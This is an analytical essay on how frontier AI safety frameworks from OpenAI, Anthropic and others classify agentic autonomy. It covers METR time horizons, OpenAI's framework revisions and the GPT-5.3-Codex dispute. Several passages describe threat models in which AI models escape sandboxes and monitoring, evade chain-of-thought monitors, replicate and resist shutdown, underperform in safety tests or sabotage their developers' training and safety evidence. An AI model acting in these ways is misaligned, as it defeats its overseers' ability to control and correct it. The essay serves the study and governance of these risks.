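# Agentic autonomy in frontier AI safety frameworks: a separate risk domain or a multiplier on every domain

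## What autonomy means in a safety framework, and the two ways to classify it

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which abilities of its most capable models would be dangerous, and which safeguards it needs before it releases or continues developing a model with those abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies sort severe risks into domains and address each one separately. The most common domains are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

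Safety frameworks differ in how they classify agentic autonomy, the ability of an AI system to carry out a long sequence of actions towards a goal without human direction. Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy" as a separate domain. NVIDIA uses a system's level of autonomy as one of the factors that set its risk category, whatever the domain. The choice matters because a model that plans better and keeps working for longer may become more dangerous in both biology and cyberattack while remaining below the threshold in each.

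### The parts of a framework

Biology is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats biological and chemical weapons as one risk domain. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each domain, meaning a plausible path from a model's capability to severe harm. It counts harm as severe if it causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the biological case, a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known pathogen that they could not make alone.

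The capability threshold is the level of ability at which that path opens. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is meaningful help to such a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. That improvement over the 2021 tools is the model's uplift. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Developers won't ask novices to make a pathogen, so they rely on proxies. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a set of biology questions. The last part is the safeguard required when a model reaches the threshold. At "High", a model needs protections against misuse before OpenAI releases it, along with tighter security. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halt further development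 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

One half of that "Critical" threshold covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat "without human intervention". So autonomy is already part of what makes a model dangerous in the biology domain.

### Four abilities under one word

Developers have used "autonomy" for at least four different things, and a model can have a good deal of one and little of another.

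Task length is the easiest aspect of autonomy to test. Anthropic's 2024 autonomy evaluation was based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). But task length measures how difficult a job a model can finish, not whether anyone was watching it work.

Operation without supervision means no person directs or checks the work between start and finish. Whether a system runs this way depends partly on the people who deploy it. A model that can finish an eight-hour job may work under someone who approves every command, while a simple script can run for months with nobody checking it.

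Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. It requires skills that a long programming exercise may not test, such as earning money, renting servers and resisting shutdown.

Automation of AI research is the exception, because developers tend to define it by its result. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, and in April 2026 the company clarified that a doubling of its researchers' productivity would not count. A laboratory could reach that pace with people in charge of every project, and something close to this seems to be happening at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and found, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate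 since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is a real case in which the automation of research advanced much further than unsupervised operation, although outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

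### Ability, permissions and propensity

All four describe what a system can do or does. Whether harm follows also depends on what the system can access and what it tends to do.

A system's permissions are the tools, network access, credentials and running time it has. If a model can find a flaw in a server and break in, running it on a machine with no network connection keeps the server safe without changing the model's ability. With a connection and a stolen password, the model is a threat as soon as someone asks it to attack. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, and it determines whether the model might attack without being asked. A criminal using a model as a tool needs it to have only ability and permissions, while an accident in which the model acts on its own initiative also requires propensity.

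Frameworks mostly set their thresholds on ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *Common Elements* quotes it, requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them choose whether to add propensity. OpenAI writes of "ability and propensity" for two concerns, models that deliberately underperform in safety tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. It defines long-range autonomy as enough autonomy to carry out a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. That definition mentions only ability, so a perfectly obedient model could meet it.

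In practice, evaluators always measure a model's ability under some set of permissions. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results, and limits both its time and the amount of text it can process. A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. A capable enough model could also change its own permissions. OpenAI warns that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past its sandbox (the sealed environment it runs in) and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and mitigate all other risks.

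### How METR measures the length of task

The standard measure of task length is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

METR begins with people. For the original study it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a piece of financial software to run some thirty times faster takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric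 mean of the successful human times. METR then runs each model on each task several times, marks every run as a pass or a failure, and fits a curve to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast that probability falls as tasks get longer.

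The slope also determines how much shorter a model's 80% horizon is than its 50% horizon. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes if the slope is 1 and an hour if the slope is 2. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of 1 or a little less.

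The large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses a simple explanation for the decline, that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. This alone would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. The actual gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for a model. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore mostly reflects which tasks the model can do, and only partly luck on a given attempt.

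The success rate that matters depends on the harm. An attacker who can easily retry may need only a 50% success rate, or much less. A system that has to run undetected for weeks needs to be far more reliable, and METR does not have enough tasks to measure 99% reliability.

The horizon can be misread in other ways. Models usually finish a task several times faster than the people did, so the horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone. It is also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in the version METR used until the autumn of 2026 lacked valid human timings, so an expert estimated their length instead. They also found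 that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks, so a tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its scores improve. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's scores and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the better scores on easy tasks made the curve steeper, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. A rule that depends on one exact horizon value would therefore be fragile. Kwa and colleagues seem right to be more confident in the slope of the long-run trend than in any single model's figure.

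### Two classifications

The reasons for a rise in the horizon matter as much as its value. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model failed because the model kept repeating an action that did not work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by the later model o1 failed this way, although o1 gave up too early more often, on tasks that were harder to begin with. Learning to stop repeating a failed step is a general agentic gain, meaning an improvement in planning, persistence, error recovery or tool use that is not specific to one risk domain. It would presumably help with a laboratory protocol or a network intrusion as much as with a programming exercise.

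There are two ways for a framework to classify such a gain. Write $a$ for a model's autonomy and $s_d$ for its skill in a listed domain $d$, such as biology. Leaving overlaps aside, the total risk is

$$R = R_0(a)+\sum_d R_d(s_d,a)$$

Classifying autonomy as a separate risk domain implies that $R_0$ is large enough to need its own threshold. That would mean a model could cause severe harm even if it had no dangerous skill in any listed domain. The usual candidate is loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts outside human direction and that nobody can readily stop. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is the strictest version of the claim, since it counts only severe harm that a model causes without using the capabilities OpenAI tracks in other domains. Few cases may qualify, because a model that spreads across other people's servers is quite likely to be hacking,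 which would fall under cybersecurity.

Classifying autonomy as a multiplier means claiming that, in several domains, $R_d$ rises with $a$ while $s_d$ stays the same. For example, a more autonomous model with the same knowledge of biology can complete a longer part of the work, or do it for many more users at once. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy fits this description because it refers to threats in domains that OpenAI already lists.

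The equation is consistent with both claims, and both can be true of the same model, but they lead to different rules. If autonomy is a separate domain, it needs its own threshold and tests, along with safeguards such as containment that apply once a model crosses the threshold. If it is a multiplier, the framework needs a rule that after a large gain in autonomy, the developer repeats its biology and cyber evaluations with the new agentic abilities in use, or requires a wider margin below each threshold. A framework that has only the separate domain will miss a gain that stays under the autonomy threshold but raises risk in every other domain, while one that treats autonomy only as a multiplier has no rule for a model that is mediocre in every listed domain but very hard to switch off.

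A good objection to adding any multiplier rule is that if developers test for biology and cyber risk with capable agents and realistic tools, the results already include whatever autonomy contributes. For instance, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that automates operations "end-to-end" against reasonably hardened targets. The objection holds to the extent that the domain tests are long, realistic and recent enough to detect autonomy's contribution. Most of the disagreement is about whether they are, which is an empirical question.

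### What the evidence can settle

The frameworks show what developers have committed to and how they classify autonomy. They are poor evidence about the size of the risk, since a company may reclassify autonomy for reasons of measurement or convenience. Given certain assumptions about how skill and autonomy combine, a theoretical model can show that gains spread over several domains would stay below each domain's threshold, but it cannot supply the actual size of those gains.

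Trend data can show whether abilities in different domains rise together, but not whether autonomy caused the rise, because larger models also know more. The data also rely heavily on work that a computer can mark. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmark horizons badly overstate performance on real research. If he is right, they might also overstate performance in real attacks, though not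 necessarily by as much.

Controlled tests come closest to isolating autonomy's effect as a multiplier, because an experimenter can hold a domain fixed and vary the scaffold, the running time or the human help. However, the permissions in these tests are artificial, and the targets do not respond as a real defender would. Incidents involve real permissions and real victims, and they are the only direct evidence of what models do in unstaged situations. But incidents are discovered and reported unevenly, and their rate cannot be calculated without a count of the uneventful runs.

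## OpenAI's texts: from tracked category to research category

OpenAI has classified autonomy both ways. In its first framework, from December 2023, "model autonomy" was one of four risk domains and could block a release by itself. In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI split that domain into three parts and kept thresholds only for automating AI research. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. Autonomy still appears in several other places in version 2, and in February 2026 one of them led to a public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its own rules.

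### Model autonomy in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI included autonomy partly because an autonomous model lets people "run scaled misuse" that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. OpenAI also reasoned that a model needs autonomy to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems, improve itself, or acquire resources.

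The point about misuse treats autonomy as a multiplier, since people misuse a model for some purpose, such as fraud or hacking. The point about prerequisites is closer to loss of control. OpenAI already had both ideas in 2023 and put them on a single scale, which suits a separate domain.

| Level in 2023 | What the model can do | Nearest equivalent in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes single actions when explicitly told to | None |
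| Medium | Reliably chains varied actions together and acquires resources, for example by renting a server or completing a freelance job; or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small, artificial codebase | Long-range autonomy, which has no levels |
| High | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a working codebase, amounting to a significant step towards self-improvement | "High" in AI self-improvement |
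| Critical | Survives and copies itself in the wild at a profit with minimal instruction; or steals its own weights despite current security; or does AI research fully autonomously | Autonomous replication (for survival and copying) and "Critical" in AI self-improvement (for research) |

The scale measured different abilities at different levels. Low and Medium depended on how many steps a model could chain together, High depended only on machine learning ability, and a model could reach Critical through any of three different abilities. A model that could run a fraud for weeks but was poor at machine learning would probably have stayed at Medium.

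OpenAI would deploy a model that scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one that scored High or lower. For a model at Critical before safeguards, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that it would not start tasks of that severity unless someone explicitly told it to. The 2023 category would therefore have stopped a model that could survive by itself on the internet, but it was a weak check on a general gain in agentic ability.

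OpenAI wrote that the risk domains were "likely to interact with each other" and that it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency. Its commitments took effect when the risk in any one domain rose, because abilities in different domains may improve at different rates. This approach is cautious if one domain advances faster than the others, but it does not address a modest rise in every domain at once, which a general gain in agentic ability would probably produce.

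### The split in version 2

In version 2 OpenAI described self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "distinct aspects" of the old category. It also published, for the first time, its criteria for what to track. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it creates a risk that meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
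- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above OpenAI's bar for severity.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the same people could not bring about the outcome at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

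OpenAI said self-improvement posed a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk because it could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities in ways that would be hard to track. It said the threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for a Tracked Category, though they might qualify later. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". The obstacle could therefore have been a missing account of how autonomy leads to harm, missing tests, or both.

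The split also raised the threshold for research automation. In 2023 a model could reach Critical by, for example, finding and validating a twofold improvement in computing efficiency with no human help. To reach Critical under version 2, it must be a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3.

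The consequences of reaching High also changed. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not deploy a model rated High in autonomy until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. In version 2, OpenAI lists only tighter security as a specific safeguard for High self-improvement, although it still requires sufficient safeguards before deploying any High model.

The largest change is in how OpenAI would respond to a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to stop improving the model until it had adequate safeguards. Under version 2, its listed response is to "convert" autonomous replication into a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI would write the threshold after finding the capability.

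### Testing the stated reason

The five criteria do not include maturity, so it is unclear which one long-range autonomy failed. It can hardly have failed plausibility or severity, because any model that meets OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy can carry out a High-level threat, and so has a path to severe harm that OpenAI has already described under another domain. Whether the risk is net new, and whether its harm is instantaneous or irremediable, depends on which threat the model carries out. For example, a large cyberattack with no skilled operators would be new relative to 2021, at least in cost, and much of its damage would be immediate.

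OpenAI has a decent case on the remaining point, measurability. METR's time horizon was new in 2025, and it comes from tasks in which no defender resists and the model doesn't need to avoid detection. OpenAI had proposed some tests in 2023, such as whether a model could buy server space, find and complete freelance work, or break through the defences around its own weights. These would have been useful early signs, but a model that can buy a server may still be far from able to run a criminal campaign.

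Still, OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria unevenly. Self-improvement does not cause severe harm directly either. In OpenAI's account, it speeds up new capabilities and risks until the company's oversight cannot keep up, which is about as indirect as autonomy's contribution to a cyberattack. The High threshold for self-improvement is also not easy to test. A model reaches it when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI can at least observe a fivefold speed-up, but it calls this a lagging indicator, so the acceleration would already have happened.

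OpenAI also uses Research Categories for capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Long-range autonomy fits that description well, which would have been a better reason for the demotion than immaturity. Autonomy meets the plausibility and severity criteria only through a harm in cybersecurity or biology, and if OpenAI already counts the harm there, tracking autonomy would count it twice. On this view, better tests would never make autonomy a Tracked Category, because the criteria suit capabilities with harms of their own, and autonomy only multiplies the harms of other capabilities. OpenAI presumably doesn't fully hold this view, since it wrote that long-range autonomy could qualify in future.

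### Where autonomy remains

Version 2 has no autonomy threshold, but autonomy still affects several decisions under it, most explicitly at the Critical level. A model can reach Critical in biology by completing the whole synthesis of a threat unaided. It can reach Critical in cybersecurity either by finding and building working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. At this level, OpenAI treats autonomy as part of the domain risk. It does so much less in the High threshold for biology, where a human novice does the laboratory work.

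OpenAI's rules on when to test cover any agentic system "that represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI says it tests with the best scaffolds available and treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do. These provisions are the closest that version 2 comes to a rule for general agentic gains, and they support the objection that good domain tests already include autonomy's contribution. Their weakness is that OpenAI gives no number for "substantial". In ambiguous cases, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

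For long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a response that applies across domains. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a safeguards report on misalignment, the possibility that the model acts against the intentions of its developer or users. This looks like a multiplier rule, but OpenAI put it under the heading "Potential response" and said it would decide how autonomy should affect deployment as the category matured. It is unclear whether the report is required for every High model or only for those that also have long-range autonomy.

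A lack of autonomy can also count as a safety argument. To show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI has to establish one or more of five claims for each known route to that harm. Four are about the model's values, its obedience to instructions, human and automated oversight, and restricted permissions. The fifth is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself. OpenAI lists no safeguard for this fifth claim because the claim depends entirely on evaluations of long-range autonomy. The same evaluation result can therefore support the safety argument in every domain, and a general gain in agentic capability could remove that support from all of them at once.

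Measuring long-range autonomy is therefore more urgent than its status as a research category suggests. OpenAI chose not to track long-range autonomy partly because the company could not yet measure it well, but still allowed itself to rely on such measurements to show that a model with dangerous capabilities was safe.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it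 violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The disagreement is about the entry for High cybersecurity in version 2. In the risk column, OpenAI says attackers could automate and scale up existing cyberattacks. It then warns that High cyber capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could let models get past sandboxing and monitoring. In the safeguards column, it requires tighter security, protections against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". None of these three requirements is conditional on autonomy.

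The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally, as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It said it had clarified this in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

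The critics' reading fits the wording better. OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, because safeguards against misalignment are a natural answer to the risk of a model escaping its sandbox, and OpenAI did make that risk conditional on autonomy. But it could easily have written the same condition into the safeguard and did not. As the Midas Project pointed out, a clarification that arrives with the release also does little for people who wanted to know the rule beforehand. In OpenAI's favour, the requirement in version 2 is about large-scale use inside the company, while much of the public argument was about the release.

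OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was still developing better methods. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not rule out that the model had this capability, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous task completion.

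The cyber results can support either view of autonomy, as a separate domain or as a multiplier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that past cyberattacks with severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI used one test for each. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking challenges, and scored 90% to its predecessor's 87% on finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications. The remaining test required multi-step operations in an emulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, and OpenAI credited it with "proficiency in autonomous operations".

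But the emulated network had no active defenders and less clutter than a real one. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on longer attack scenarios, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of them from end to end. The model often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of the attack over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. It did much better on short, self-contained tasks, scoring 86% in network security and 72% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though only 53% in evasion.

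These results make it fairly likely that OpenAI was right about the model, at least for cyberattacks. A model that cannot finish a simulated intrusion probably cannot carry out a severe one without direction. The earlier model's lead on a benchmark for autonomous tasks showed that it was ahead of its competitors, not that it could run an attack. If OpenAI had good evidence, though, version 2 offered a simpler way to use it. OpenAI could have accepted that the misalignment requirement applied, met it by claiming that the model lacked autonomous capability, and set out the evaluations in a safeguards report.

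OpenAI was also more cautious about uncertainty in cybersecurity than in autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, yet it treated the model as lacking that capability because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cyber standard to autonomy, it might well have had to put the misalignment safeguards in place even on its own interpretation of the rule. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had set "canary" scores in advance, and a model that reached them got the stricter treatment by default. Version 2 has no comparable score for long-range autonomy, which probably contributed to the difference.

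SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it, as Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained. The position of one phrase in a table can therefore determine whether a company has a legal duty. The California Attorney General's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

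OpenAI put autonomy back into a domain with levels in its next text, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has a much lower severity threshold, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its four domains are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

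OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model that evades its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. There are three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks of many steps but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow situations and after heavy prompting.
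- At Tier 2, its impact is broadly that of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works autonomously for extended periods. It is also stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

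This measures general ability more clearly than the 2023 scale did, because it no longer uses machine learning as a proxy for every other kind of work. However, each tier combines autonomy with deception, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify a model that became as persistent and capable as a human expert but no better at avoiding monitors. If a tier requires both, a purely agentic gain could leave the model at Tier 1 while making it more useful to an attacker.

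OpenAI also attaches no specific safeguards to the tiers. It considers them when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety, and withholds a model if the risk is too high. It calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

Other parts of the document may be more useful for registering a general gain. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to revising its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its judgement that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and new uses or integrations with OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. These rules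 cover changes in permissions as well as ability, and OpenAI doesn't have to assign a change to a domain before applying them, but it does have to notice that the change is material.

### Astra and the promised rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a preliminary finding that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, the top of its cybersecurity scale, for Astra, a model still in development (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced monitoring for risky actions and signs of misalignment across its agentic applications, six months after arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra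 computing.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the rewrite. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in the framework, much of which dated from 2023. It described stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards for alignment and security, and tougher requirements for scaling up the later stages of training. These changes don't settle whether autonomy should be a Tracked Category, but all of them could help with a model made dangerous by a general gain in agentic ability.

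The rewrite was late by OpenAI's own plan. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI based that conclusion on Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". So autonomy was part of the finding, even though OpenAI has no autonomy threshold. The finding does not quite establish long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, since a model can write exploits unaided and still be unable to run a whole attack. But it makes the February argument much harder to repeat, because a company that relies on a model's lack of autonomy would have to explain why a model that can do the hardest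 part of an intrusion unguided could not do the rest.

OpenAI's later texts move further from domain thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results). OpenAI says it is "working on a framework to codify these practices". Such a requirement would apply to a general gain in agentic ability whether or not the model had crossed a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, likewise arranges safeguards by stage, from research to external deployment. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by then, so long-range autonomy was still a Research Category without a threshold nineteen months after OpenAI gave it that status.

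## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, other developers and lawmakers place autonomy

The three leading developers have all stopped treating autonomy as a risk with its own threshold. Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a milder "checkpoint" in October 2024, Google dropped its autonomy domain in February 2025, and OpenAI split up its autonomy category that April. All three kept thresholds for automating AI research. Microsoft, by contrast, made autonomy one of its main categories. The European Union and California both included autonomy in their rules, but in different forms.

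### Anthropic: from replication to research

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs that it could replicate itself and adapt without human help.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with the checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it would no longer have to apply them. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer thought replication at this level called for ASL-3.

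Models soon exceeded the level of the checkpoint. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range, and its estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was above that range. METR uses different tasks from Anthropic, and its estimates are imprecise, but Anthropic probably can't learn much about its current models from a checkpoint at this level.

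In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It worried that AI could improve faster than the company could evaluate it, and thought that automated AI research might also be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it can fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level when it can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

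If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In a note in its May 2025 update, Anthropic wrote that its threat models for AI R&D-4 mostly involved "autonomous internal sabotage" rather than the theft of a model's weights. So the threshold was partly a proxy for loss of control and did not only address the speed of research. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would have the skill to interfere with Anthropic's work, and Anthropic would presumably give it the access too.

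By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply this proxy. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February as well.

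This seems a sensible way to handle a threshold that a developer can no longer measure well. Anthropic did much of the work that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required, without having to determine whether the model had crossed it. That same week, OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as lacking long-range autonomy.

### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one for automated research.

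Anthropic's sabotage threshold is now its closest equivalent to an autonomy threshold. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

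This threshold depends on both a model's abilities and its permissions. The same model could meet it inside Anthropic, where it writes code and runs experiments, but not in a customer's chat window. A model meets the threshold if it could commit sabotage when someone or something directed it to, whether or not it is inclined to. Propensity matters later, when a developer has to argue that sabotage will not happen. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first rely heavily on the limits of the model's abilities. A general improvement in agentic ability would weaken that argument, much as it would weaken OpenAI's claim that a model lacks autonomous capability.

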